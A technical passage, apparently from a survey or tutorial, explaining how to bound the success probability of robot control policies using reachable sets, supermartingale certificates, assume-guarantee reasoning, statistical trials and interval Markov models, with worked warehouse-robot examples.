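In one simulated test, a wheeled robot had to visit two regions in either order and avoid two obstacles. To estimate which states the robot could reach at each step, the program drew 600,000 states from the current set, simulated one step from each, took the convex hull of the results and padded it by 0.03. According to the theorem behind this method, each padded hull contains every state reachable in that step with probability above 0.9996. The program found a sequence that runs one controller for 7 steps and another for 26. Wang and colleagues report that the robot completes the task over these 33 steps with probability at least 0.9996³³, or 0.9869.

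That figure is better read as a confidence level, because the randomness it describes is in the program's samples, not in the robot's journey. If the sampled sets are large enough, every run succeeds as long as the disturbances stay within their assumed limit. The calculation does not estimate how often the robot would fail if a set is too small.

With 50,000 samples the computation took 12 seconds instead of 66, but the padding had to grow to 0.1. The padded sets then overlapped the obstacles on the second leg, and the program rejected a plan it had accepted before. It can also miss workable plans because it keeps the first controller that achieves a move, although another might leave the robot better placed for the next move. And it drops a move that fails when started from the current set, even if the move might have worked had the robot driven somewhere else first.

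Wang and colleagues then tried a 43-step plan on a real robot. The robot completed the task from all 11 starting positions they chose, although some of its paths went slightly outside the computed sets. When they put oil on one wheel, the robot left the sets and hit an obstacle. The oil probably caused disturbances larger than the theorem assumes, so the accident does not contradict the theorem.

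### Repairing a split that is too coarse

A region that looks reasonable on a floor plan can still contain a place from which the agent cannot continue. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that looks for such faults in an abstract graph and changes the graph to remove them. It works on top of a learning algorithm such as DiRL. When the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples runs of that policy and tries a series of changes, starting with the smallest.

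The authors tested each change on a simulated building with a fault designed for it. The percentages are estimated success rates.

| Change to the graph | Fault in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached | Part of the goal was a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Add the surroundings of observed failures to the states to avoid | The shortest route used a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
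| Insert a waypoint at the midpoints of successful runs | The route was too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| Keep only the entry states from which runs succeeded | The goal was out of reach from some entry states | 40% | 80% |
| Add a detour through another region of the graph | The direct path was blocked | 0% | Success by the detour, no rate given |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. A bound for the new graph is therefore also valid for the original specification. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new specification is achievable, because it holds trivially for a specification that no run can satisfy. They also point out that no refinement method can be both sound and complete, since the underlying problem is undecidable for general continuous systems.

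The success rates are estimates from 1,000 runs per edge and five repetitions of the training, and they are not backed by a proof. None of the rates in the table reaches the experiments' deliberately high target of 0.99. In a building of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from near 0 to about 60%. AutoSpec could not help another learning algorithm, LSTS, because the policies for three of the regions never succeeded and so gave it no successful runs to work from.

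When such a tool drops bad entry states before verification, it raises the bound of one subtask but gives the subtask before it a smaller target, so the earlier bound needs a new proof. If the dropped states are where the whole task starts, part of the improvement may come from no longer counting hopeless starts, even though the warehouse robot may still have to start there.

### Components that run at the same time

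So far only one subtask has been active at a time, and a set of states was enough to describe the hand-over. Some systems have parts that run in parallel. If a second robot shares the only charger, the two robots affect each other throughout the shift, so the interface between them has to describe behaviour over time.

The usual approach is assume-guarantee reasoning. The analyst verifies one component under an assumption about the rest of the system, and then verifies that the rest satisfies the assumption. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume−Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, developed this for components with random behaviour, with finite automata to express the assumptions and guarantees. They write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system satisfies G". With probabilities attached, the basic rule is

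if ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩≥p and ⟨A⟩≥p M₂ ⟨G⟩≥q, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least q.

Let M₁ be the second robot and A the property that it never blocks the charger for more than 20 steps in a row. Let M₂ be our robot and G the property that its battery never runs out during the shift. The first condition requires A to hold with probability at least, say, 0.99, whatever our robot does. The second requires G to hold with probability at least 0.97 in any surroundings where A has probability at least 0.99. Together, they imply that G holds with probability at least 0.97 when both robots are running. This bound is 0.97 rather than 0.99 × 0.97 because the second condition already allows for shifts in which the other robot blocks the charger for too long. A model checker can test the second condition by searching for surroundings in which A has probability at least 0.99 but G has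 probability below 0.97, without building a model of both robots together.

Finding a good assumption is the hard part, because it must be weak enough for the second robot to meet but strong enough for our robot to use. In the original framework, people had to write the assumptions themselves. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems Using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) introduced a method that learns them automatically. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) applied assume-guarantee contracts to autonomous systems with neural components. More recently, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applied the idea within a single network, splitting its verification into smaller problems that need less memory.

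The word "true" in the first condition means that the claim about M₁ assumes nothing about M₂. If the claim about each component could instead rely on the other, the two claims together might not guarantee progress. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow aisle. Analysis of the first shows that it will eventually leave the aisle if the second eventually makes room, and analysis of the second shows the same with the roles reversed. Both results are correct, but the robots can still block each other indefinitely, because each proof assumes what the other is meant to establish and neither guarantees that one of the robots will move first.

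Circular reasoning can be valid if something breaks the circle, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues also give circular rules. One component may satisfy a property unaided, and the other claims can build on it. Or each robot may be guaranteed to behave correctly at the next step if the other has done so up to now. If both behave correctly at the start, it follows that they do so at every later step. A guarantee that something will eventually happen doesn't provide such a starting point.

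### Where splits go wrong

A split can pass the composability test and still be wrong, usually because the regions leave out something that affects what happens next.

The policy's own memory can also make a bound inapplicable, which is easy to overlook. Neary and colleagues allow policies that depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and a recurrent neural network stores a summary of that history. Suppose the testers start every trial of Deliver with this memory blank. In operation, the memory already holds a summary of the trip to the shelf when Deliver begins. The robot's position is inside the entry region, but no trial covered that memory, so the bound doesn't apply. The simplest remedy is to clear the memory at every hand-over. Otherwise the memory has to be treated as part of the state, and the definition of the entry region has to include which memory contents are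 acceptable.

The hand-over can fail if the robot's estimate of its position or battery level is wrong. Neary and colleagues assume a mechanism that ends a subtask as soon as the agent reaches the exit region. A real robot must detect this with its sensors. If the sensors place it at the shelf when it is still half a metre away, Deliver starts outside its entry region. The same happens if the battery gauge reads 41% when the true level is 38%. Proving the next subtask's guarantee for an entry region enlarged to cover the sensor error solves both problems.

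Exit regions can also be too large. Enlarging an exit region improves the bound for the subtask that ends there but makes the next one harder. If Fetch may stop anywhere within a metre of the shelf, it might succeed with probability 0.999, while Deliver manages only 0.90 from the worst of those positions. If Fetch has to stop within 20 centimetres, both might reach 0.99. The product rises from about 0.90 to 0.98, although Fetch's own success probability falls. An analyst who tunes each subtask separately will therefore tend to choose the wrong region.

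Subtasks that share a resource can fail in sequence if each was analysed assuming a full supply. Say Fetch uses at most 60% of the battery and Deliver at most 50%. Each succeeds from a full charge, but together they may need 110%. If the regions describe only positions, the exit of Fetch lies inside the entry of Deliver, so the test passes. Adding the battery level to the regions exposes the conflict, because Fetch is only guaranteed to leave at least 40% at the shelf and Deliver may need 50%.

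The same applies to time when the whole task has a deadline. With the limits in the table, a delivery takes up to 350 steps without recharging and up to 850 with it. If the deadline is 600 steps, a delivery with recharging can miss it even when each subtask finishes within its own limit.

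## Proving a success bound for one subtask when the dynamics are known

Once the analyst has split the task, each subtask needs a success bound that holds from every state in its entry region. Model checking can provide this bound when the environment model is finite and small. But a robot with a continuous position and speed has infinitely many states, so the analyst needs a proof that covers them all at once. A certificate lets the analyst derive a bound for whole runs from a few conditions on single steps.

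### Four conditions on one function

The certificate for a reach-avoid task is a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Žikelić and colleagues define a RASM as a continuous function V on the states that meets four conditions, for some number λ above 1 and some ε above 0:

- **Non-negativity:** V(x) ≥ 0 in every state x.
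- **Start:** V(x) ≤ 1 in every state of the entry region.
- **Safety:** V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state.
- **Decrease:** from every state outside the target where V(x) < λ, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε.

We can think of V as a danger level. It is low where the robot starts and high in the people zone. Until the robot reaches the dock, the policy lowers V on average at every step, though any single step may raise it.

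"Known dynamics" means that the analyst has a formula that gives the next state from the current state, the action and a random disturbance, and knows the disturbance's exact distribution. Disturbances at different steps must be independent. The policy must choose its action from the current state alone, so any memory it has must be part of the state x.

### Why failure has probability at most 1/λ

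The proof follows a run until the robot reaches the target or V reaches λ, then freezes the run there. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) gives a short version in four steps.

1. The run stops with probability 1. V starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε per step on average and cannot fall below 0, so the expected number of steps before the run stops is at most 1/ε.
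2. The expected value of V when the run stops is at most 1. It was at most 1 at the start, and no step raised it on average.
3. Let q be the probability that the run stops because V reached λ. These runs alone contribute at least qλ to the expected value of V, and no other run can contribute a negative amount. So qλ ≤ 1, which gives q ≤ 1/λ.
4. All other runs stop in the target, and V has stayed below λ throughout. By the safety condition, they never entered an unsafe state.

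The subtask therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. To certify 0.99, the analyst needs λ = 100.

Each condition is necessary. If V could be negative, then in step 3 a large negative value in the target could offset frequent visits to the unsafe region. If the decrease condition only required V not to rise, a robot that never moves would satisfy it by keeping V constant, but its run would never stop.

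The same argument shows that a run from each starting state x fails with probability at most V(x)/λ. V may also reach λ outside the unsafe region. Because the decrease condition does not apply where V is λ or more, the designer can let V be that high in dead ends, such as a corner the robot can't get out of. The proof then counts every run that enters the corner as a failure.

### A walk to check by hand

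Suppose the robot is 5 cells from the dock and the people zone begins 15 cells from it. At each step the robot moves one cell towards the dock with probability 0.7 and one cell away with probability 0.3. Let x be its distance from the dock, and try

V(x) = b^(x − 5)

for some b above 1. V is positive everywhere and equals 1 at the start. At the edge of the zone it is b¹⁰, so λ = b¹⁰. A step towards the dock divides V by b and a step away multiplies it by b, so the expected next value is V(x) times

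0.7/b + 0.3b.

If this factor is below 1, V falls on average at every step. The smallest drop, at x = 1, gives ε.

| b | Factor per step | λ | Certified success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.917 | 57.7 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 1,024 | 0.9990 |
| 2.3 | 0.994 | 4,143 | 0.99976 |
| 2.5 | 1.030 | 9,537 | None, because V rises on average |

For this walk, the probability of reaching the zone before the dock is exactly ((7/3)⁵ − 1) / ((7/3)¹⁵ − 1), or about 0.0002, so the true success probability is about 0.9998. The certificates with b = 1.5, 2 and 2.3 are all valid, and their bounds are all below this value. But the bound for b = 1.5 allows a failure probability of 1.7%, which is 84 times the true one. If the subtask requires a success probability of 0.99, b = 2 proves it and b = 1.5 doesn't, although the robot behaves the same in both cases, so a bound that is too low may reflect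 the choice of certificate rather than a fault in the policy.

However, the looser certificate remains valid as long as the probability of a step away from the dock is below 0.4, while the certificate with b = 2 is valid only below one third. This is an advantage when the model is only approximate, as the section on model errors explains.

The bound 1 − 1/λ sets no time limit, but the subtasks defined in the previous section have one. We can use the factor per step to bound the probability that a run exceeds it. With b = 1.5, runs that are still going after 100 steps contribute at most 0.917¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00017, to the expected value of V. In each of these runs the robot is at least one cell from the dock, so V is at least 1.5⁻⁴, or about 0.2. The probability that a run is still going is therefore at most 0.00017/0.2, which is below 0.0009. The certificate with b = 2 bounds the probability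 of reaching the zone by 0.001. These two bounds add up to less than 0.002, so the robot reaches the dock safely within 100 steps with probability at least 0.998, a better result than either certificate gives alone. The certificate with b = 2 would give only about 0.90, because its bound on unfinished runs is 0.095.

### Safety without a destination

Some subtasks only require the robot to stay out of the unsafe region. The analyst can then drop the target and set ε = 0, so V no longer has to fall on average, as long as it doesn't rise. V is then called a stochastic barrier function, which Stephen Prajna and colleagues introduced in 2004. It proves that the robot avoids the unsafe region forever with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. In the walk, b = 7/3 makes the factor exactly 1 and gives a failure bound of 0.000209, very close to the true 0.000206. However, this V doesn't show that the robot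 ever reaches the target.

A barrier function of this kind covers an infinite horizon, which is often too strong a requirement. If a patrolling robot has any fixed chance of straying into the zone at every step, however small, it will eventually do so with probability 1, and no barrier function with λ above 1 exists. For a horizon of T steps, the analyst can allow V to rise by up to c per step on average. Its expected value is then at most 1 + cT, so the failure probability is at most (1 + cT)/λ. This bound grows with T, as the robot's actual risk does. With c = 0.001, T = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the bound is 0.011.

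### A tighter bound from the same certificate

The 1/λ bound ignores how long the robot needs to reach an unsafe state, and Žikelić and colleagues use this time to improve the bound. They replace the fixed drop ε with a factor γ below 1, so that the expected next value of V is at most γV(x), and require V to be at least some positive δ outside the target. They prove that every RASM with a fixed ε also meets these conditions, with γ = (λ − ε)/λ, and that the converse holds.

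The new bound needs two further assumptions. V must have a limited slope L, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the robot must move at most Δ per step. V can then rise by at most LΔ per step, so it needs at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ, where N is (λ − 1)/(LΔ) rounded down. Žikelić and colleagues conclude that the task succeeds with probability at least

1 − γᴺ/λ.

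The new bound follows from dividing V at step t by γᵗ. The division cancels the average shrinkage, so the result is still a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less. If V first reaches λ at step t, the divided value is at least λ/γᵗ, which is at least λ/γᴺ because t is at least N. Step 3 of the earlier proof, with λ/γᴺ in place of λ, then gives the bound. The printed proof freezes the divided value one step too early for this argument to work, but freezing it when V reaches λ fixes the proof.

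For γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the paper compares the two bounds:

| λ | 1 − 1/λ | 1 − γᴺ/λ, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.91820 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99866 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

The printed values use N = 2λ, while the theorem gives N = 2λ − 2. The effect is small. For λ = 100, the theorem's value is 0.99863.

A larger problem is that the table keeps L fixed while λ grows. V has to rise from 1 to λ between the entry region and the unsafe region. The step size in the table comes from the paper's test environment, a square of side 3 divided into nine rooms. The theorem measures distance by adding the changes in the two coordinates, so no two points in this square are more than 6 apart. A function with slope 5 can rise by at most 30 over that distance, so it can't reach λ = 100. A slope of 16.5 would be just enough, but then N is 60 and the bound is 0.9945. N can't exceed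 the number of full-sized steps between the entry region and the unsafe region. If a wall is five steps away and γ is 0.99, the new factor reduces the failure bound by only about 5%.

The improvement is larger when V shrinks quickly and the danger is far away. In the walk with b = 1.5, the robot needs at least 10 steps to reach the zone, and 0.917¹⁰ is about 0.42, so the certified probability rises from 0.983 to 0.993. We found the 10 steps by counting directly. The slope formula would give N = 2 and a bound of only 0.985, because V is steepest next to the zone.

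### Finding a certificate by training

We could guess the form of V for the walk, but for a neural policy that steers a robot with continuous motion, a program has to search for it. One approach is to choose a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and have a solver find the coefficients. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems whose dynamics and controller can be written as polynomial inequalities. It also extends certificates to requirements that repeat forever. Most neural policies don't fit that description, so other researchers make V a neural network too and train it.

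Training alone doesn't prove that a network meets the conditions everywhere, because it can meet them at a million sampled states and violate them at a state in between. The usual remedy is a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier. Badings and colleagues use a version of this loop.

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy.
2. The learner trains the network for V. It samples states and penalises V wherever it breaks a condition. It also adjusts the policy, so that V falls more reliably.
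3. The verifier covers the state space with a grid of cells and checks the conditions on every cell, with a safety margin.
4. If every cell passes, V is a certificate and the loop ends.
5. Otherwise the verifier checks whether a failed cell contains a genuine violation. If none does, the margin may be the only problem, and the verifier splits the failed cells into smaller ones and checks those. If there is a genuine violation, it passes the failed cells' centres to the learner, which adds them to its training states, and the loop returns to step 2.

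The margin turns a check at one point into a proof for the whole cell. Let τ be the largest distance from the cell's centre to any other point in it. If the robot starts at that other point instead of the centre, its action changes by at most τ times the slope of the policy, L_π. Its next state then changes by at most τ · L_f · (1 + L_π), where L_f is the slope of the dynamics, and V at the next state changes by at most τK, where

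K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1)

and L_V is the slope of V. The verifier therefore requires the expected next value from the centre to be below the lowest value of V in the cell by more than τK. With L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, K is 20. If V falls by 0.1 on average from the centre, τ must be below 0.005, and in practice smaller still, because V may be lower elsewhere in the cell.

To bound the expected value, the verifier also divides the range of the disturbance into cells and uses the highest possible V in each. This requires the disturbance to have a fixed maximum size. Badings and colleagues use a triangular distribution, which meets this requirement. Their assumptions exclude normal distributions because these have no maximum, even if extreme values are very rare.

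Step 2 can change the policy, so the policy that the loop certifies may differ from the original. Earlier test results describe the original policy, so an engineer who wants to verify an existing policy has to repeat the tests or keep the policy fixed and train only V. Keeping it fixed makes the search harder, especially if the policy reacts sharply to small changes in the state, because a large L_π increases the margin. For their main experiments, Badings and colleagues trained the initial policies with a penalty on steep slopes.

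### How the grid grows with dimension

The number of cells is the main obstacle to using this method on larger systems. Suppose each state variable has a range of length 2 and the margin requires τ = 0.01. Distances are summed over the coordinates, so with d variables each side of a cell can be at most 2τ/d long, and each variable's range must be divided into 100d intervals. The last column assumes that the verifier checks a million cells per second.

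| State variables | Intervals per variable | Cells | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (position) | 200 | 40,000 | Under a second |
| 3 (and heading) | 300 | 27 million | 27 seconds |
| 4 (and speed) | 400 | 26 billion | 7 hours |
| 5 (and battery level) | 500 | 31 trillion | About a year |

Splitting only the cells that fail saves much work, since large cells are enough wherever V falls steeply. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so including one that seems minor, such as the battery level, can make the method unusable. This is another reason to split the task, because a subtask may need fewer variables or cover a smaller part of the warehouse, although a recharging subtask still needs the battery level.

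Certifying a higher success probability also requires a finer grid. To certify a probability ρ, V must rise from 1 in the entry region to 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region, which is a million for ρ = 0.999999. A function this steep has a large K, so the cells must be tiny.

### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues reduce the slope by training the logarithm of V. The start condition becomes log V ≤ 0, and the safety condition becomes log V ≥ log(1/(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.999999 the network now has to reach only 13.8. The walk shows the difference clearly, since the logarithm of b^(x − 5) is (x − 5) log b, a straight line. The decrease condition becomes

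log E[V(next state)] ≤ log V(x) − ε,

where E is the expected value. The bound on the success probability follows as before, because V itself is still a RASM. The benefit is in the margin. In an example in the paper with ρ = 0.9999, the logarithmic check allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, which in two dimensions means over 3,600 times fewer cells.

The paper's second improvement is a better estimate of the slopes. Computing the exact slope limit of a neural network is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds, and a loose bound requires more grid cells than necessary. A simple method multiplies together the largest possible effect of each layer. Badings and colleagues record which neurons matter less to the later layers and give them less weight. For a small example network, their bound is 4, while the simple method gives 10.

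They tested both improvements in 2024 on a computer with one graphics card. The table lists the highest probability certified for each simulated system and the average search time. For every system except the drone, a result counts only if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes. The last column gives the best result of the same loop without the improvements.

| System | State variables | Highest probability | Time | Without the improvements |
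|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 s | 0.999 in 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 0.999999 | 175 s | None |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s | 0.8 in 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s | 0.8 in 252 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.999999 | 454 s | None at 0.9 or above |
| Planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 s | None |
| Drone | 4 | 0.9999 | Up to 90 min, 5 of 10 runs | Not reported |

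With two state variables, raising the required probability from 0.8 to 0.999999 at most doubles the average time. Adding state variables increases the time much more. The drone results are preliminary, and half of those runs failed. All the systems are simulations with known equations, and their policies are small networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. None of the policies takes camera images as input. Verifying one that does would require a model of how states produce images, and a grid would be infeasible if each pixel were a state variable.

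Like the formula G ¬zone, these certificates cover the robot only at the model's time steps. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) also covers the times between steps by training certificates for systems that move and receive random disturbances continuously. Its examples include an inverted pendulum with a neural controller.

More recent work has tried to avoid the computationally intensive search. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) starts from the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate this function. The paper proves that, with a suitable reward, subtracting the value function from a constant gives a certificate, provided that the policy meets the specification with probability 1 and the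 expected time to reach the rewarded states has an upper limit. The theorem covers continuous states, but the experiments use only a finite grid world, where the value function can be computed from a system of equations. A learned value function would contain errors, so a verifier would still have to check the certificate's conditions in every state. According to the paper, existing methods of constructing certificates for this class of specifications scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces.

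### What a failed search means

If the loop runs out of time, the analyst learns very little about the policy. The policy may be unsafe, or its true success probability may be just below the required one, in which case no certificate exists. But the policy may also be good enough, and the loop may have failed because the network for V was too small, the training was unlucky or the grid was too coarse. Even a genuine violation only shows that this V is not a certificate. In the walk, b = 2.5 violates the decrease condition in every state, yet the robot succeeds with probability 0.9998.

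In their experiments, Žikelić and colleagues gave each search up to four hours. The search failed for a single policy meant to cross all nine rooms, which is easy to explain because this policy occasionally hit a wall in simulated runs. The search also failed on part of the simplest route, through the bottom right room, and it isn't clear from the paper whether the policy or the search was at fault. For the pairs of rooms where the search succeeded, the certified probabilities were between 57.7% and 75.1%. The true probabilities seem to be a good deal higher, since none of the plotted runs along the route they finally chose reached an unsafe area. Žikelić and colleagues state that their algorithm doesn't guarantee tight bounds.

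If certification fails, the analyst can simulate the policy to look for collisions. If the simulation finds any, the policy needs more training, or the entry region needs to exclude the states they start from. If it finds none, a lower target probability may work. Žikelić and colleagues automate this with a binary search for the highest probability they can certify. The analyst can also split the subtask again, which shortens each part and may remove a state variable. If none of this helps, the analyst can fall back on a bound from trials, which needs no certificate but holds only at a stated confidence level.

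### Certificates or reachable sets?

The main alternative for known dynamics is to propagate a set of possible states step by step, as in the racing-car proof. This method usually allows a disturbance to take any value within its limits, without assigning probabilities to those values. In the walk, the set of possible positions after 10 steps includes the edge of the people zone, because all ten steps could be away from the dock. The analysis correctly shows that not every run is safe, but it can't show that ten such steps in a row have a probability of only 0.000006. A certificate can use the step probabilities, so it can still prove a success probability of at least 0.999.

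Reachable sets are preferable when the disturbances are small and bounded and the controller keeps pulling the robot back to its path. In that case, they prove that every run succeeds within a known number of steps. They also cover only states near the robot's actual path, whereas a certificate must satisfy its conditions wherever V is below λ. This can make reachable sets practical for systems with too many variables for a grid. However, the padding added at each step accumulates over the horizon. A certificate avoids this because the verifier checks one typical step from every state, and the conclusion holds for runs of any length.

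A third method replaces the continuous system with a finite model whose transition probabilities are given as intervals that contain the true values, then applies probabilistic model checking. It handles probabilities and doesn't require finding V, but it too needs a grid over the states, so it has the same limit as the number of variables grows.

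## Bounding one subtask from trials or from a model built on data

The certificates in the previous section require a formula for the dynamics and the exact distribution of the disturbances. The analyst often has only a simulator that returns the next state, or logs of past runs. The analyst can still compute a success bound, but it comes with a confidence level, because a poor policy can perform well in a lucky sample.

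### Counting successful trials

The simplest approach is to run the subtask n times and count the successes. Researchers call this statistical model checking when a program judges each run against a temporal specification. The policy and the environment can be black boxes, so a larger network or more state variables only make each run slower.

The test with 299 deliveries in the first section is one case of a general rule. If n independent trials all succeed, the testers rule out every success probability p for which pⁿ is below 0.05, and the smallest value left is

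p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials this gives 0.990. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound on the failure probability is roughly 3/n.

If k of the trials fail, the testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · (1 − p)^i · p^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of n. The left side is the probability of at most k failures, and for k = 0 it is pⁿ again. With 3 failures in 300 trials the bound is 0.974, although 99% of the trials succeeded. Testers who also want an upper limit allow an error of 0.025 at each end, which gives an interval from 0.971 to 0.998.

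Testers have to choose the number of trials, n, and the permitted number of failures in advance. Showing a success probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no failure, or 473 with at most one. If testers plan 299 trials but extend to 473 whenever they see exactly one failure, and pass the robot if it doesn't fail again, a robot whose true success probability is just below 0.99 passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let testers look at the results as they come in, because the error limits account for every look. If engineers repair the policy after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

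### What the trials cover, and what they cost

Each trial needs a time limit, so that a run in which the robot wanders forever counts as a failure. For a reach-avoid task, the resulting bound also holds without the limit, since a delivery within 150 steps is still a delivery. For "stay out of the zone", the bound holds only up to the time limit, and the section on model errors explains why no amount of data is enough for an unbounded horizon.

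The bound also applies only to the starting distribution that the testers sampled. Suppose the robot always fails from a spot that makes up 0.1% of the entry region. If the testers draw starting positions uniformly, all 300 trials miss this spot with probability 0.74. Their lower bound of 0.99 is correct for the average success probability over the region, but the only lower bound that holds from every entry state is 0. The testers can divide the entry region into cells and run a full set of trials in each, but this multiplies the number of trials and still bounds only the average within each cell.

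Conditions that all the trials share cause a similar problem. Three hundred deliveries on one dry day provide no evidence about wet floors.

Rare failures are expensive to exclude. The last column assumes that a trial takes five minutes.

| Success probability to show | Trials needed without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.99 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 10 days |
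| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 104 days |

A good policy can easily fail such a test. The long-aisle policy from the first section succeeds with probability 0.995, which meets the requirement of 0.99, but it completes 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a failure rate of at most about 1 in 2,800 deliveries. A longer test that permits some failures is more likely to pass policies like this one.

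Testers can use fewer simulator runs if they make failures more common. They might raise the probability of a wheel slip from 0.001 to 0.05, then multiply each run's result by the ratio of the run's true probability to its altered probability. The average of these weighted results still estimates the true failure rate. This technique, called importance sampling, requires knowing the simulator's probabilities, and a badly chosen change can make the whole estimate depend on a few runs with very large weights.

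### Models with intervals instead of probabilities

A model built from data can give a bound for every part of the entry region. The model is usually an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), in which each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. It represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within these limits and add up to 1. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that an interval MDP without control inputs reduces to an interval Markov chain. The same reduction occurs once the policy has made all the choices.

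In this example, a robot can be in the aisle, the dock or the people zone, and the run ends when it reaches either of the last two. The first two columns of numbers are the limits for one step from the aisle.

| Next state | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Aisle | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Zone | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To find the lowest possible probability of reaching the dock, a program uses worst-case value iteration, also called robust value iteration. It starts with a value of 1 for the dock and 0 for the aisle and the zone. It then looks for the probabilities within the limits that make the expected next value as low as possible. Every next state first receives its lower limit, which uses up 0.86. The program hands out the remaining 0.14 in order of value, lowest first. The zone can take 0.04 and the aisle 0.07 before they reach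 their upper limits, so the last 0.03 has to go to the dock. The new value of the aisle is

0.83 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.83.

This is the guaranteed probability of reaching the dock within one step. A second round gives 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.83, or about 0.930, and further rounds approach 0.943. The same calculation using the best case instead of the worst approaches 0.989. If all the intervals are correct, the true success probability lies between 0.943 and 0.989.

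The program can use different probabilities in each cell and at each visit, which keeps the lower bound valid but can make it pessimistic. If the real uncertainty is about a single slip rate, that rate is the same everywhere, but the worst case can combine a high rate where slipping is dangerous with a low rate where slipping would help.

### From noise samples to intervals

In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) derive such intervals from recorded disturbances. They assume linear dynamics with known coefficients, and noise whose distribution is unknown but doesn't depend on time or state. Their program designs a controller and bounds its probability of success at the same time.

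1. The program divides a bounded part of the state space into cells, each of which becomes one state of the model. One extra state represents everything outside, and entering it counts as a failure.
2. Each action aims at a target point, the centre of a cell. An action is available in a cell only if the controller could hit the target in one step from every point of the cell if there were no noise. The next state is then the target plus the noise, wherever in the cell the robot was.
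3. The program adds each of N noise samples to the target and counts how many of the resulting points land in each cell.
4. It converts each count into an interval for the transition probability.
5. The model checker PRISM finds the policy with the highest worst-case success probability. If this is below the required value, the program doubles N and repeats the calculation.

The lower limit in step 4 solves the Clopper–Pearson equation above, with β/(2N) instead of 0.05 on the right-hand side, where β is the permitted error for one interval. If all N = 300 samples land in a cell and β is 0.01, the lower limit is 0.964. The cells are fixed before sampling, so the counts follow a binomial distribution and the less cautious β/2 would be enough, which raises the limit to 0.982.

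The journal version, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), compares these intervals with those from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound whose width doesn't depend on the count. Hoeffding's intervals are slightly tighter for probabilities near one half but much wider near 0 and 1. In the example with 300 samples, Hoeffding's lower limit is only 0.906. The width near 0 matters most for safety, because entering a dangerous area should be rare.

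For a cell that no sample hits, the theorem behind the intervals still allows a positive probability, up to 0.036 for 300 samples and 0.0012 for 12,800, but the program sets it to 0. This leaves out real transitions. For a simulated drone in turbulence, the model had 9.5 million transitions with 25 samples and 24 million with 12,800, because the extra samples hit cells to which the smaller model had assigned probability 0. If the zone is one of these cells, the reported bound can be too high. Using the upper limit would be safe, but the guarantee would become weak over a long horizon. A patrolling robot with a probability of up to 0.0012 of entering the zone at each step has a guaranteed probability of only about 0.3 of staying out for 1,000 steps.

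### Confidence in the whole model

The drone experiment used β = 0.01, which is the permitted error for a single interval. The final bound depends on all of them. The 2023 version therefore adds up the errors, so the probability that any interval is wrong is at most

α = β × (number of actions) × (number of states).

The drone model has 25,515 actions and 25,516 states, so with β = 0.01 the formula gives an α in the millions, which guarantees nothing. For 95% confidence in the whole model, β has to be about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The intervals widen only slowly as β shrinks. With 12,800 samples, this change in β raises the upper limit for a cell that no sample hits from 0.0012 to 0.0026. On a regular grid many of the intervals coincide, so a larger β is enough. The program also doubles N repeatedly, taking ten rounds to go from 25 to 12,800 samples. Each round is another chance to pass by luck, so α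 has to cover all ten.

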